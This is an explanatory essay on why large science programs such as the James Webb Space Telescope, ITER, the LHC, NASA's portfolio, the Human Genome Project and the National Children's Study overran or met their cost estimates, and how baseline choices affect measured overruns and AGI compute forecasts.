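# Why big science programs underestimate their costs, and what that means for AGI forecasts

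## What is a cost overrun and how is it measured?

Governments that build particle colliders, space telescopes and other large scientific instruments often pay far more than they first expected. This happened with the fusion reactor ITER and the James Webb Space Telescope, and rising costs have led legislators to cancel other projects partway through. AI companies now plan to spend more than any such project has, and many forecasts of when AI will match human experts depend on how much computing capacity that money buys. If the companies misjudge their costs in the same way, those forecasts may need correcting, and so may expectations about how much money the companies must raise and how much they will have left for safety. But the size of an overrun depends on which estimate is compared with the final bill, so the same project can have an overrun of 9 percent or 140 percent.

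### The standard measure

Researchers and auditors express a cost overrun as a share of the estimate:

overrun = (actual cost − estimated cost) ÷ estimated cost

A bridge estimated at $2 billion that ends up costing $3 billion has an overrun of 50 percent. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl measured overruns this way for 258 road, rail, bridge and tunnel projects worth $90 billion. Actual costs were 28 percent above the estimates on average, and 86 percent of the projects cost more than estimated. The researchers first had to decide what counts as the estimate, which costs to include and what unit of money to use.

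Cost estimates vary widely in quality. *Types of Cost Estimates*, part of the guidance for auditors from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, describes a "rough order of magnitude" estimate that one person can produce in hours from limited data. GAO warns that such an estimate should never be considered fit for a budget. A full program estimate can take a large team many months and covers the life-cycle cost, from the first design work through construction and operation to disposal. Flyvbjerg and colleagues counted only construction costs. Either choice is legitimate, but comparing a construction estimate with a life-cycle cost will show an overrun even if the project stayed on budget.

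Inflation causes similar confusion. Current prices are the dollars a government pays out each year, while constant prices express every cost in the dollars of one chosen year. GAO's *Inflation Adjustments* explains that estimators normally work in constant prices to compare costs across years, then convert to current prices for the budget request. Strictly speaking, an overrun is measured by comparing estimated and actual costs in constant prices. Otherwise a long project looks worse than a short one just because prices had more time to rise.

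### One bill, three overruns

The baseline is the estimate against which officials later judge cost and schedule. Suppose a space agency builds a telescope for a final cost of $2.4 billion, in constant prices and with no change to the design. The agency's director first mentioned $1.0 billion in a speech, before any detailed engineering. The legislature approved the project at $1.6 billion. Midway through construction, after problems with the mirror, the agency reset the budget to $2.2 billion.

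| Baseline | Estimate | Final cost | Overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public figure | $1.0 billion | $2.4 billion | 140% |
| Figure at approval | $1.6 billion | $2.4 billion | 50% |
| Figure after the reset | $2.2 billion | $2.4 billion | 9% |

The arithmetic is correct in both the top and bottom rows, but an opponent of the telescope will quote the top row and the agency's press office will quote the bottom one.

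Flyvbjerg and colleagues defend the middle row, which measures overruns against the estimate at the time of approval. Project promoters object that judging forecasters by this estimate is unfair, because designs, quantities and unit prices all become firmer later. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that legislators base their decision on this estimate and cannot use better figures that arrive afterward. They add that if the immaturity of the estimates were the only problem, the estimates would be too high about as often as too low, and in their data they are not.

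The size of a cost overrun depends on which date counts as the decision to build. The Dutch government formally decided in 1996 to build the Betuweroute, a freight railway of about 160 kilometers that runs inland from the port of Rotterdam. The line had cost 4.663 billion euros by its completion in 2007. *Lock-in and Its Influence on the Project Performance of Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure* (2013) gives an overrun of 12.7 percent against the 1996 estimate. But according to the study, the cabinet had begun a planning procedure in 1992 from which it could no longer withdraw, and against the 1992 estimate the overrun is 64.6 percent. *Cost Overruns in Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (Cantarelli, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2010) similarly distinguishes between a "formal" and a "real" decision to build. The formal date has the advantage of being in the public record,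 whereas the real one depends on a historian's judgment about when withdrawal became impossible.

NASA, for example, sets the baseline at a formal review that follows the preliminary design, according to GAO's *NASA* (2026), an annual assessment of the agency's large projects. Of the 36 major projects in the assessment, 17 had not yet reached that point. Officially, these projects cannot overrun, no matter how much their expected cost has risen since they were first proposed.

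After that review, if development cost grows by 15 percent or a major milestone slips by six months, NASA "replans" the project without changing its baseline and may have to report to Congress. If development cost grows by 30 percent, NASA must "rebaseline" the project, replacing the old commitment with a new one, and Congress must reauthorize it for work to continue beyond a set period. The Low Boom Flight Demonstrator, an experimental supersonic aircraft, was rebaselined. It first flew in October 2025, one year late by the new baseline and more than three and a half years late by the original.

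Resetting the baseline can help managers once a project has drifted far from its plan, because the accumulated deviation can hide new problems that they could still fix. But resetting a contract's baseline usually erases the record of past deviations, as GAO's *Overtarget Baselines and Schedules* notes. GAO's example of the danger is the Airborne Laser, a missile-defense program whose main contract grew from about $1 billion in 1996 to about $2 billion in 2003 while the program went through several restructurings and rebaselines. GAO's *Information Technology* estimated, from a survey of 180 federal computing projects, that about 48 percent of the government's major ones had changed their baseline at least once, some because their goals or funding had changed and others because the original figure was wrong.

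The cost estimate at approval is the best default for judging forecasts, and an estimate made after the baseline is reset is close to useless. The first public estimate also matters if people made commitments based on it.

### What the figure contains

Careful planners add contingency, money for costs they expect but cannot yet itemize. GAO's *Cost Estimating and Assessment Guide* describes the usual method. Estimators assign a range of possible costs to each part of the project, then run a simulation that repeatedly draws a cost from each range and adds them up. The totals form a curve that shows the probability that the project will stay within a given budget. Managers choose the probability they want, and contingency is the budget at that probability minus the original single-figure estimate.

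The distribution of a project's possible costs is usually skewed, because costs can rise far above the estimate but can fall only so far below it. The average cost is therefore higher than the median, typically between the 55th and 65th percentiles. An agency that honestly budgets every project at the median, with even odds of staying within budget, will still overrun on average. A positive average overrun doesn't prove bad faith, or even bad estimating.

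The measured overrun also depends on whether the budget includes contingency. If the telescope's approved $1.6 billion included $0.3 billion of contingency, the overrun is 50 percent against the whole budget and 85 percent against the itemized part. *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2013) uses the more lenient method, counting only costs in excess of contingency. NASA's official figures are lenient in the same way because its baselines include reserves at both the project level and headquarters.

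For particle accelerators, what an estimate includes can matter more than any error in it. Shiltsev (2014), in *A Phenomenological Cost Model for High Energy Particle Accelerators*, compared 17 large machines and found two accounting conventions. "European accounting" covers the industrial contracts for major items such as tunnels and magnets, plus the associated labor. The American "total project cost" adds research and development, engineering design, management, inflation, contingency, overheads and sometimes the particle detectors. Shiltsev put the American figure at 2.0 to 2.5 times the European one, a range drawn from talks about US participation in international projects. Roser, Brinkmann and colleagues (2022), who compared proposals for the US particle physics community in *On the Feasibility of Future Colliders*, say the difference can often reach a factor of 2.0.

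Estimates often omit staff costs too. The sponsors of two proposed European colliders, FCC-ee and CLIC, gave Roser and colleagues cost estimates that left out personnel.

The International Linear Collider, another proposed machine, had a 2013 estimate of $7.8 billion under European accounting. Shiltsev's conversion to total project cost gives $13 billion to $19 billion. Anyone who compared the first figure with a final cost calculated the American way would see an overrun of roughly 70 to 140 percent, even if every contract had come in on budget. These conversions are rough, with ranges as wide as 35 percent either way, so a reader can use them to spot a bad comparison but not to correct it precisely.

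### When the project itself changes

A project's scope is what it is meant to deliver. Expanding the scope raises the cost even if the original estimate was sound, and builders criticized for an overrun often say this is what happened. *Megaprojects and Risk* (2003) reports correspondence in which the managers of two large bridge and tunnel links, the Great Belt in Denmark and the Øresund between Denmark and Sweden, made this argument. They said that design changes that politicians had approved, such as those to protect the environment, should not count as overrun, and that overrun should be measured from a baseline set after those changes.

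Flyvbjerg and colleagues answer the general argument with the case of a light rail line in Los Angeles, which got safer crossings, better sidewalks and new fences after approval. A railway always needed safe crossings, so an estimate without them was too low, even if one could call the result a different and safer railway. Promoters also have a motive to leave such items out at first and add them slice by slice once the project is secure, a practice nicknamed "salami tactics".

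That seems right for anything the project could not have done without. It is much less convincing when the sponsor decides it wants more. Suppose that $0.3 billion of the telescope's final cost paid for a second camera, which astronomers requested after approval and the agency freely agreed to buy. The telescope that the legislature approved then cost $2.1 billion, an overrun of 31 percent, and the other $0.3 billion was a separate purchase. The US Department of Energy's guidance, *Establish Performance Baseline*, sensibly requires a project to fix its scope and required performance along with its cost and schedule, so that an auditor can later tell whether the project grew or the same work became more expensive.

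### Paying more and buying more

The same separation is harder to make in AI, and more important. Discussing it requires a few terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds experts at nearly all cognitive work, although forecasters differ on the exact threshold. Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They depend on compute, the computing capacity that trains and runs those models. Much of it is in the data centers of hyperscalers, the few companies that own the largest cloud facilities, including Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment.

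Take a company that plans a data center with 100,000 chips for $4 billion, or $40,000 per chip with the building and power included. If it ends up paying $5 billion for those 100,000 chips, it has an overrun of 25 percent. If it decides halfway through to install 200,000 chips and pays $8 billion, its spending has doubled and its overrun is zero. Most real cases will mix the two:

actual spending ÷ planned spending = (actual unit cost ÷ planned unit cost) × (actual quantity ÷ planned quantity)

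Buying 150,000 chips at $50,000 each costs $7.5 billion, or 1.875 times the plan. The unit cost is 1.25 times the planned figure and the quantity is 1.5 times, but only the increase in unit cost is an overrun. When a lab such as OpenAI changes its spending target, outsiders cannot work out either factor from the headline number alone.

Quantity and price can't be fully separated, because quantity affects price. Roser and colleagues use a manufacturing rule for accelerator parts in which the cost of the nth unit is proportional to 1/n^b, with b usually between 0.2 and 0.4. Under that rule, doubling a large order raises the total bill by only 52 to 74 percent. GAO's *Cost Estimating Challenges* observes that when a government cuts the number of units it buys, the average cost of each typically rises. For chips in short supply, large orders may instead push the price up.

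Higher unit costs and larger quantities have opposite effects on an AGI forecast. A higher unit cost means that a given sum buys less compute than the forecaster assumed. A larger quantity means more compute, which implies an earlier date if compute drives progress. Someone who sees capex far above an old projection and concludes that AI is "over budget", as a telescope might be, could move the forecast date in the wrong direction.

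It is more useful to measure overruns against planned capacity than against the goal of AGI, because chips and megawatts can be counted. A lab might object that it set out to deliver AGI and that the chips were only a means. If it needs twice as many chips as it expected to reach the same ability, it has paid twice the price for the same thing, which looks like an overrun. This is a serious objection, and it resembles the argument about the Los Angeles crossings. But nobody can specify AGI in advance as an engineer specifies a mirror, and a company that buys more chips may be aiming higher or serving more customers. The amount of compute that AGI requires is better treated as a separate uncertainty.

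## How far have large physics and space projects exceeded their estimates?

The James Webb Space Telescope cost NASA nearly twice its official baseline and almost ten times the lowest early estimate. ITER and the Large Hadron Collider also cost more than their sponsors first said, though by very different amounts. People who write about overruns pick projects like these because they went badly, so they are weak evidence about the typical project. More than half of NASA's major projects since 2009 have stayed within 15 percent of their baselines, and three very large projects account for almost half of the total overrun.

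### The James Webb Space Telescope

James Webb is an infrared observatory with a 6.5-meter mirror. NASA designed it as the successor to Hubble and launched it in December 2021. The estimates below come from GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2012), except for the last row, which comes from a later review in the same series, also titled *James Webb Space Telescope*.

| Date of estimate | Estimated cost | Planned launch | Final cost above this estimate |
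|---|---|---|---|
| Before approval | $1.0–3.5 billion | 2007–2011 | 177–870% |
| March 2005 | $4.5 billion | 2013 | 116% |
| April 2009 (official baseline) | $4.964 billion | June 2014 | 95% |
| 2011 (new baseline) | $8.835 billion | October 2018 | 10% |
| After the 2018 replanning | $9.7 billion | 2021 | – |

These sums are not adjusted for inflation, so rising prices during the delays account for part of the growth. *How much does the James Webb Space Telescope cost?* (Dreier, 2021) puts NASA's lifetime cost for the telescope at about $10.8 billion in 2020 dollars. That total excludes the rocket, instruments and sensors that Europe and Canada contributed, worth roughly €700 million and CA$200 million respectively.

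When the estimated cost of the James Webb Space Telescope reached $4.5 billion in 2005, GAO attributed about half of the increase to delay. NASA had lost a year because of a late decision to use a European Ariane 5 rocket, and another ten months because its budgets for 2006 and 2007 were too tight. Delay adds cost even if nothing is redesigned, because engineers and contractors stay on the payroll. New requirements and other changes explained more than a third of the increase, and a larger contingency reserve explained the rest.

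In 2006 an independent team told NASA that a contingency of about 19 percent was too low for a telescope as complex as James Webb and recommended 25 to 30 percent. NASA added reserves before it set the baseline in 2009, but the final cost was still almost double that baseline. Another panel concluded in 2010 that the technical work was going well but that the baseline had never reflected the most probable cost. In 2011 NASA set a new baseline that added $3.9 billion and 52 months, with a more realistic schedule for essentially the same telescope. Problems during assembly and testing then forced NASA to replan again in 2018, which added almost $0.9 billion.

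The James Webb Space Telescope's 2011 cost increase has been reported as both 78 percent and 140 percent. GAO's 78 percent figure is for life-cycle cost. The 140 percent figure is for development cost alone, which had risen from $2.58 billion to nearly $6.2 billion. It comes from NASA's formal notice to Congress, which *NASA Acknowledges James Webb Telescope Costs Will Delay Other Science Missions* describes. The dollar increase is similar by either measure, but it is a smaller percentage of life-cycle cost because that total also includes early design and operations.

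### ITER

ITER, under construction in southern France, is an experimental reactor meant to show that fusion can produce 500 megawatts of heat from 50 megawatts of heating. Its members are Europe, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. They contribute mostly finished components rather than cash, and each must deliver its components whatever they cost to make. The European Commission's *ITER status and possible way forward* (2010) therefore concluded that nobody would ever know the final construction cost of the whole machine. The best available series of cost figures is for Europe, which is responsible for five elevenths of the construction.

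| Plan | Estimated cost | Planned operation |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | €5.9 billion in total, €2.7 billion for Europe (2008 prices) | After about ten years of construction |
| 2010 | €6.6 billion for Europe (2008 prices) | First plasma in November 2019 |
| 2016 | About €12 billion for Europe | First plasma in December 2025, full fuel in 2035 |
| 2024 | A further €5 billion for the project | Research operation in 2034, full fuel in 2039 |

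Plasma is the hot, electrically charged gas in which fusion takes place. The full fuel is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen.

Europe's share of ITER's cost rose by 146 percent between 2001 and 2010 in constant prices. According to the accompanying staff paper, the European Commission's *Status of the ITER Project* (2010), Europe's cash payments to the central organization rose by 56 percent, from €945 million to €1,475 million. The cost of the components that Europe had to supply nearly tripled, from €1.7 billion to €5.1 billion. An expert group traced more than half of the growth in component costs to the project itself, mainly design changes, the assessment of technologies and quality assurance. The rest came from pressures that would affect any construction project, such as higher prices for materials and labor.

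Some of the new components would make success more likely. If the reactor couldn't work without them, they count as overrun rather than larger scope, like the railway crossings in Los Angeles. The 2001 estimate also left out the European agency that buys the components, because it didn't exist yet. The agency's running costs and other activities added another €650 million.

The European Commission warned against estimating the cost of the whole machine by scaling up Europe's €6.6 billion, because costs rise differently in each member's factories. Scaling gives about €14.5 billion, while *Big Science and the Large Hadron Collider* (Giudice, 2011) lists a construction cost of $17.9 billion, or about €12.8 billion at the exchange rate it uses. The gap between the two totals suggests the Commission was right.

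The 2016 plan moved first plasma to December 2025. According to the European Commission's *EU contribution to a reformed ITER project* (2017), this was the earliest technically achievable date, with no contingency in the schedule. In 2018 the European Court of Auditors found that construction costs were more than €5 billion, or 82 percent, above the 2010 estimate, as Research Professional News' *Fusion and medicines projects downplay auditors' concerns* (2018) reported. An 82 percent increase on Europe's €6.6 billion implies a total of about €12 billion, roughly four and a half times the 2001 figure if the auditors also used 2008 prices.

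ITER abandoned its 2025 date for first plasma before that year arrived. Under the latest plan, Baseline 2024, research operation begins in 2034, and the machine reaches full magnetic energy in 2036 and runs on full fuel in 2039, according to a presentation by Becoulet of ITER. The full-fuel date is comparable between the two plans, and it slipped by four years. The nine-year gap between the old date for first plasma and the new date for research operation is a misleading measure of delay because the milestones differ. World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline* explains that first plasma was to be a brief test at 100 kiloamperes, with much of the assembly still to come. Research operation now means running at 15 megaamperes, 150 times the current, in a much more complete machine.

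Baseline 2024 adds about €5 billion to ITER's cost, according to *ITER's new project baseline*, a summary by the Polish plasma research institute IFPiLM. The new plan includes more heating systems, longer commissioning and an inner wall of tungsten instead of beryllium. ITER's director-general, Barabaschi (2025), writes that the project has also had to repair the joints of the vacuum vessel sectors and the cooling pipes of the thermal shield. The repairs are plainly overrun. The tungsten wall is harder to classify, because it makes ITER more like the power plants that should follow it and so arguably makes the experiment more useful.

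Europe's bill has kept rising. The European Court of Auditors estimates it at €25.8 billion, up by €4.2 billion (Feore, 2026, *Brussels bets on fusion power*). This may not be comparable with the 2001 figure of €2.7 billion, because the Commission's later budgets combine construction with running costs.

ITER's recent progress has been better. In November 2025, ITER (2025) reported that the project was somewhat ahead of schedule and spending less than planned. Workers also installed the sixth of nine vacuum vessel modules almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). Both comparisons are with a schedule from 2024, so they are good evidence about the current management but not about the forecasts of 2001 or 2010.

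### The Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) accelerates protons around a 27-kilometer ring at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Barish (2010), who was then directing the design of the International Linear Collider, writes in *Cost and cost growth in science megaprojects* that CERN's member states approved the LHC in 1995 at 2.6 billion Swiss francs, plus 210 million for the experiments. A review in 2001 raised the budget and moved the start from 2005 to 2007. By the time the machine was running in 2010, costs had grown "well beyond the original budgets", although the project is often regarded as having had a modest overrun.

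How far beyond depends on what one counts. Giudice, a theorist at CERN, gives the costs from the laboratory's own budget, in billions of Swiss francs:

| What the figure covers | 1995 budget | Later cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine and experimental areas, materials only | 2.6 | 3.76 | 44% |
| The same, with CERN staff | 2.6 | 4.98 | 92% |
| Also CERN's spending on detectors and computing | 2.81 | 6.51 | 132% |

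The top row is probably the closest match, since European estimates often leave out staff. But the later cost reflects more than a decade of inflation and includes research, injectors, tests and early operation, some of which the 1995 budget may not have covered. The true overrun on the machine was therefore probably below 44 percent. That is modest next to James Webb or ITER, but may not be far from the 28 percent that Flyvbjerg and colleagues found for ordinary transport projects.

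The LHC's total cost was higher than any row shows, because outside universities and laboratories paid for most of the detectors. The materials for ATLAS, the largest detector, cost 540 million francs. CERN's share of the detectors ranged from 14 to 20 percent.

Much of the extra money went into the superconducting magnets that steer the protons, which run at 1.9 degrees above absolute zero. Barish attributes the growth largely to problems with the magnets and an approved figure that was too low from the start. CERN avoided one large risk by putting the LHC in a tunnel it had dug for an earlier collider, whereas the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas, which Congress cancelled in 1993, needed a new one. Reusing a tunnel lowers the estimate as well as the final cost, so it reduces the percentage overrun only to the extent that digging a new one would have gone over budget.

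### The rest of the portfolio

Finding the typical overrun requires a list of projects chosen without knowing how they would turn out. GAO provides one for NASA. Every year it reviews all of the agency's projects with a life-cycle cost above $250 million, including little-known ones.

In July 2026, 18 of these projects were in development, the phase in which NASA builds and tests hardware. GAO found that three had exceeded their previous year's estimates, by a total of $501.4 million. Orion, the capsule that carries astronauts toward the Moon, accounted for $261 million of this because its launch was delayed by seven months. The upgraded version of NASA's Space Launch System rocket added $229.4 million because major parts were late. The remaining $11 million came from NISAR, a radar satellite that NASA built with India, whose launch was delayed while engineers investigated an unrelated Indian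 launch failure.

Ten of the other projects reported no change, two reported slightly lower costs, and two were new to the list. The low-boom aircraft slipped by another month, with no reported increase in cost.

Together, the 18 projects exceeded their baselines by nearly $4.7 billion. Orion alone accounted for about $3.5 billion of that, roughly 51 percent over its $6.8 billion baseline.

A longer record is more informative than a single year, which can mislead. In 2025 GAO reviewed 53 major NASA projects that had finished development since 2009 or were close to finishing. Of these, 23 (43 percent) had exceeded their cost estimates by at least 15 percent, the threshold at which NASA must notify Congress. Three projects from Artemis, NASA's program to return astronauts to the Moon, had together overrun by nearly $7 billion, almost half of the total overrun for all 53.

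A single project therefore has slightly better than even odds of staying near its budget. For a government that pays for all the projects, the few that go far over budget matter more than those odds.

Size may not be the reason large projects exceed their estimates. The National Academies' *Powering Science* (2017) describes a study of missions launched between 1998 and 2011, which compared small missions led by individual scientists with larger ones led by NASA centers. The small missions cost $226 million on average and the larger ones $620 million, but costs grew by a similar percentage in both groups. Orion and the James Webb telescope cost far more than $620 million, however, so the study can't show whether costs grow by a larger percentage in projects of several billion dollars. GAO says NASA still struggles most to control costs on its most expensive and highest-priority projects.

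The National Academies also report an improvement after 2006, when NASA began budgeting projects to have a 70 percent chance of staying within cost. By 2016, average growth in development cost across 12 projects had fallen to about 1.3 percent. That average excludes the James Webb Space Telescope because its cost growth was so much larger than the others'. Excluding it is reasonable when describing a typical mission, but a forecast of total cost has to include the worst case. The projects had also become technically easier, as the average number of critical technologies in each had dropped from 4.9 in 2009 to 2.3 in 2016.

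All of this evidence comes from NASA projects and can't represent the accelerators and observatories that the US Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation build, which go through different approval procedures.

### Why the total can fall without any savings

GAO's running total of overruns covers only projects in development at the time, so a project's overrun is dropped from the total when it launches. Between the 2025 and 2026 reviews, the total rose from $4.4 billion to $4.7 billion. The projects' estimates had grown by a net $478.2 million, but two projects left the list, which removed $167.3 million of past overruns.

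NASA's total overrun should fall by much more next year, to well below $1 billion, unless the remaining projects get worse. Orion flew with a crew in April 2026, so its $3.5 billion overrun will no longer be counted. NISAR and the low-boom aircraft will remove over $600 million more, and the upgraded rocket's overrun will also disappear because NASA has dropped the project. NASA will not have recovered any of this money. New projects will make the record look better still, because they rarely report an overrun in their first year of development.

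A project can also report no overrun because nobody has updated its estimate. Mobile Launcher 2, the planned launch tower for the upgraded rocket, officially had no overrun when NASA halted construction in February 2026. But according to GAO's analysis, the contractor's costs could have exceeded the amount allowed in the baseline by more than $100 million.

### What the official baseline leaves out

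Because NASA sets its baselines only after the preliminary design review, the James Webb Space Telescope's official overrun excludes cost growth before April 2009. By then the estimate had risen by $1.5 billion to $4 billion, depending on which early figure is used for comparison.

The National Academies defend the practice, arguing that a design can change a great deal before the review and that many early figures come from a mission's advocates or were never proper estimates. They consider the independent estimates that accompany the baseline "the only valid ones". The baseline is the right standard for judging a project manager, who shouldn't have to answer for early figures that someone else published.

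NASA's official baseline is a poor standard for judging the people who chose the James Webb Space Telescope. The National Research Council ranked the telescope as the top new initiative in astronomy in 2001, when estimates of its cost still ranged from $1 billion to $3.5 billion. Astronomers would not have a baseline to consult for another eight years. Since the 2010 astrophysics survey, the law has required the National Academies to assess the cost and technical risk of the missions they consider, a requirement that makes sense only if early estimates matter. An investor or forecaster who relies on the first announced price of an AI data center is in the same position as the astronomers of 2001, and NASA's official overrun percentages would understate the risk.

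### Projects that kept to their budgets

NASA launched the Interstellar Mapping and Acceleration Probe in September 2025, three months before its committed date and below its baseline for development cost. The project moved its remaining $22.2 million in development reserves into operations, where a little over half went to cover cost increases the team had already identified. The saving on the whole mission was therefore smaller than the saving on development.

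Costs can be controlled on first-of-a-kind machines too. In 2017 the European Commission reported that JT-60SA, a fusion device that Europe and Japan were building, was on budget, though it was still unfinished. It belongs to the same family of reactors as ITER but had two partners rather than seven.

Apollo is the largest example. According to Giudice, cost estimates ranged from $20 billion to $40 billion when Congress approved the program in 1961. The estimate was $22.7 billion by 1966, and the final cost was $19.4 billion, just below the bottom of the original range. A range that wide is hard to exceed, and few sponsors today would present one to a legislature.

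## Why did some biology programs overrun while the Human Genome Project did not?

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 to read the 3 billion chemical letters of human DNA, and it finished early and close to its estimated cost. Its central task consisted of small repeated steps that became much cheaper during the project, and researchers did most of them late. But repetition alone doesn't keep a program on budget. The National Children's Study was meant to repeat the same observations on 100,000 children, but following a child never became cheap, and the US government cancelled the study in 2014 after allocating more than $1.3 billion to it.

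### What the genome project cost

The Human Genome Project's sponsors told Congress that it would cost about $3 billion in 1991 dollars and finish by the end of 2005. It ended in April 2003. The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which led the American effort with the Department of Energy, announced in *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003) that the final cost was $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, 10 percent below the estimate.

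The project's early finish is more certain than its saving. The Department of Energy's *Budget* lists US funding for each year, and the figures for 1990 to 2003 total $3.7 billion before adjusting for inflation. Adjusted for US consumer prices, that is about $2.8 billion in 1991 dollars up to fiscal 2002, or $3.1 billion with all of fiscal 2003, although about half of that year fell after the announcement. NHGRI's *Human Genome Project FAQ* gives the $2.7 billion, also in 1991 dollars, as the cost to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) alone, but in the Department of Energy's table NIH's share is $2.7 billion before any adjustment for inflation. Elsewhere NHGRI says that precise accounting was difficult but that $3 billion is close to the true figure. The safest conclusion is that the project roughly met its estimate.

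The US also had help with the Human Genome Project from laboratories in Britain, France, Germany, Japan and China, which did part of the sequencing. The Sanger Institute near Cambridge was one of the project's five largest producers of sequence. The US figures leave out what those countries spent, so the project's total cost was higher.

The $3 billion paid for studies of disease, work on mice, flies and yeast, new technology, computing methods and research on ethics, as well as for sequencing the human genome. Congress also set the funding year by year, so if the sponsors had badly underestimated the work, the first sign would probably have been an unfinished genome rather than a larger bill. The early finish is therefore better evidence of a sound estimate than the final cost is.

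The 2003 genome sequence was "finished" only by NHGRI's technical standard, which required fewer than one error per 10,000 letters and allowed gaps only where existing technology could not read the DNA reliably. The sequence covered about 99 percent of the regions that contain genes, with fewer than 400 gaps. Roughly 8 percent of the whole genome was missing, and researchers did not publish most of that until 2022.

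One could call those gaps a hidden overrun, since completing the genome took more money and 19 more years. But biologists could use the sequence despite the gaps, whereas a railway can't be used without safe crossings, and the project had promised only what the technology of the time could deliver. Still, this definition of completion helped the budget a great deal because it let the project stop before it reached the most difficult letters, while NASA could not have launched the James Webb telescope without its most difficult parts.

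### How sequencing became affordable

When scientists first proposed the Human Genome Project in the mid-1980s, the Nobel laureate David Baltimore estimated that sequencing the genome would take 100 years, according to *Notes from a Revolution* in Issues in Science and Technology. His estimate was plausible if sequencing did not get faster. Price was as serious an obstacle as speed. At one dollar per letter, a single pass through the genome's 3 billion letters would have used up the entire budget, and an accurate sequence requires several passes.

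Laboratories could divide the Human Genome Project's work into very small pieces. They broke the DNA into fragments, read each one, and used computers to put the fragments back in order. Twenty centers in six countries shared the job. A failed run spoiled only a few fragments, and a center that found a faster method could use it on all the remaining ones. An agency that builds a single telescope also learns from its mistakes, but it can't recover their cost through savings on later telescopes.

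Lowering the cost of sequencing was one of the Human Genome Project's main goals. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, sequencing capacity in 1998 was far greater than at the start, but the project still needed a two- to threefold improvement to reach its targets. It later achieved that improvement. The Department of Energy reports that the consortium took four years to produce its first billion letters of DNA and less than four months to produce the second billion. The cost per letter fell between 1996 and 2004.

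Researchers did most of the human sequencing after much of this improvement. They spent the early years largely on mapping chromosomes, studying simpler organisms and developing better machines, and did not finish the first human chromosome until 1999, nine years into the project. More of the funding also came later. NHGRI's *Funding History* shows that annual support for its research centers grew from $8.3 million in 1990 to $53.1 million in 1997, while ordinary research grants less than doubled. The US government provided more than half of its total funding for the project in the last five of the fourteen fiscal years.

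Cheaper sequencing can explain only part of why the Human Genome Project stayed within its budget, because sequencing the human genome took up only a small fraction of that budget. Much of the rest went to research grants, whose total an agency can set in advance. Sequencing was the part that could have caused an overrun if its price had stayed high.

The project also faced competition from a private company, Celera Genomics, which set out in 1998 to sequence the genome within three years. Two years later the public consortium announced a draft that covered 90 percent of the gene-containing regions. Competition probably helped the project finish early. It is less likely to have saved money, since a race usually encourages spending, but growth in US funding slowed from about 12 percent a year in the five years before 1998 to less than 8 percent a year in the five years after.

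Nobody could have been sure of this outcome in 1990. Bruce Alberts, who chaired the committee that recommended the project in 1988, recalled that its members did not know whether 99.9 percent accuracy was possible. Collins, Morgan and Patrinos, three of the project's later leaders, say that when its first director, James Watson, left in 1992, some people feared it would miss its deadline and exceed its budget. They also admit to making many mistakes in the following years. The planners were right to expect better technology, but they were probably lucky that it arrived in time.

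### The National Children's Study

Congress authorized the National Children's Study in 2000. NIH planned to follow 100,000 American children from before birth to age 21 and measure how their surroundings affected their health. In about 2005 the study's supporters put the total cost at $2.7 billion, according to California Healthline's *National Children’s Health Study Requires Additional Funds*. NIH then told the Senate for several years that it would cost about $3.1 billion. By the time researchers were recruiting families, the projected cost had risen to about $6.7 billion, according to The New York Times' *National Children's Study Is Looking for Pregnant Women*. These totals cover more than two decades and may not use the same year's prices, but inflation is unlikely to explain a doubling within a few years.

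NIH knew about the increase before Congress did. In 2009 the Senate Appropriations Committee complained that NIH had only recently shared much higher internal estimates, and called the delay "a serious breach of trust".

Recruitment was one of the National Children's Study's problems. A planning document, *Detailed Summaries of Sample Size and Budget Constrained Cost Estimates* (2004), assumed that recruiters would have to contact 12 women for each one who joined, at a cost of $600 per recruit. In 2009 the study began a pilot in seven locations, where staff went door to door looking for eligible women. They aimed to enroll about 1,750 pregnant women in 12 months, but by April 2010 they had enrolled about 800, according to the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *The National Children's Study 2014* (2014). If most of the pilot's costs were fixed, each participant cost about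 2.2 times as much as planned.

Response rates were at least as good as in other large studies, but the recruiters found fewer pregnant women and births than they had expected. The planners had underestimated how much searching the study would need.

Even so, recruitment was not the main reason the estimate rose. At $600 each, 100,000 recruits would cost $60 million. If each cost ten times as much, the total would rise by $540 million, about 15% of the $3.6 billion difference between NIH's figure and the later one. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council also note that the projected cost had reportedly risen well before anyone took the new recruitment results into account. Most of the expected work was in years of visits, measurements and sample storage.

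After the poor start, NIH replaced the study's leaders and spent the money meant for the main study on more pilots. By 2012 it was testing five recruitment strategies in 40 locations. It repeatedly changed its plan for choosing families, moving from households to doctors' offices to hospitals, and between August and October 2013 it switched to a different list of hospitals. The study's purpose also changed, from testing specific hypotheses in 28 topic areas to mainly collecting data for future researchers to use as they liked. Outside reviewers received a 745-page research plan for their 2008 assessment. For the 2014 assessment they received 56 pages, and they never received the detailed procedures they requested.

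Some of those involved blamed the number of demands placed on the study. "Too many people loaded this study with their own desires and wishes," Ellen Silbergeld, a former member of its advisory committee, told Undark (2016). Other critics blamed dysfunctional management and weak support from NIH leaders.

In 2014 the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council estimated that fieldwork for the first seven years of the main National Children’s Study would cost $1.3 billion to $1.6 billion, excluding many other costs. That June, NIH's director put the main study on hold and asked whether it was feasible at all within a tight budget (Collins, 2014, *Statement on National Academy of Sciences Report on the National Children’s Study*). A working group decided that it was not, according to COSSA's *NIH Discontinues the National Children’s Study*. NIH cancelled the study on December 12, after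 more than $1.3 billion had gone to a project that never got beyond its pilots (McCarthy, 2014, *US cancels plan to study 100 000 children from “womb” to age 21*).

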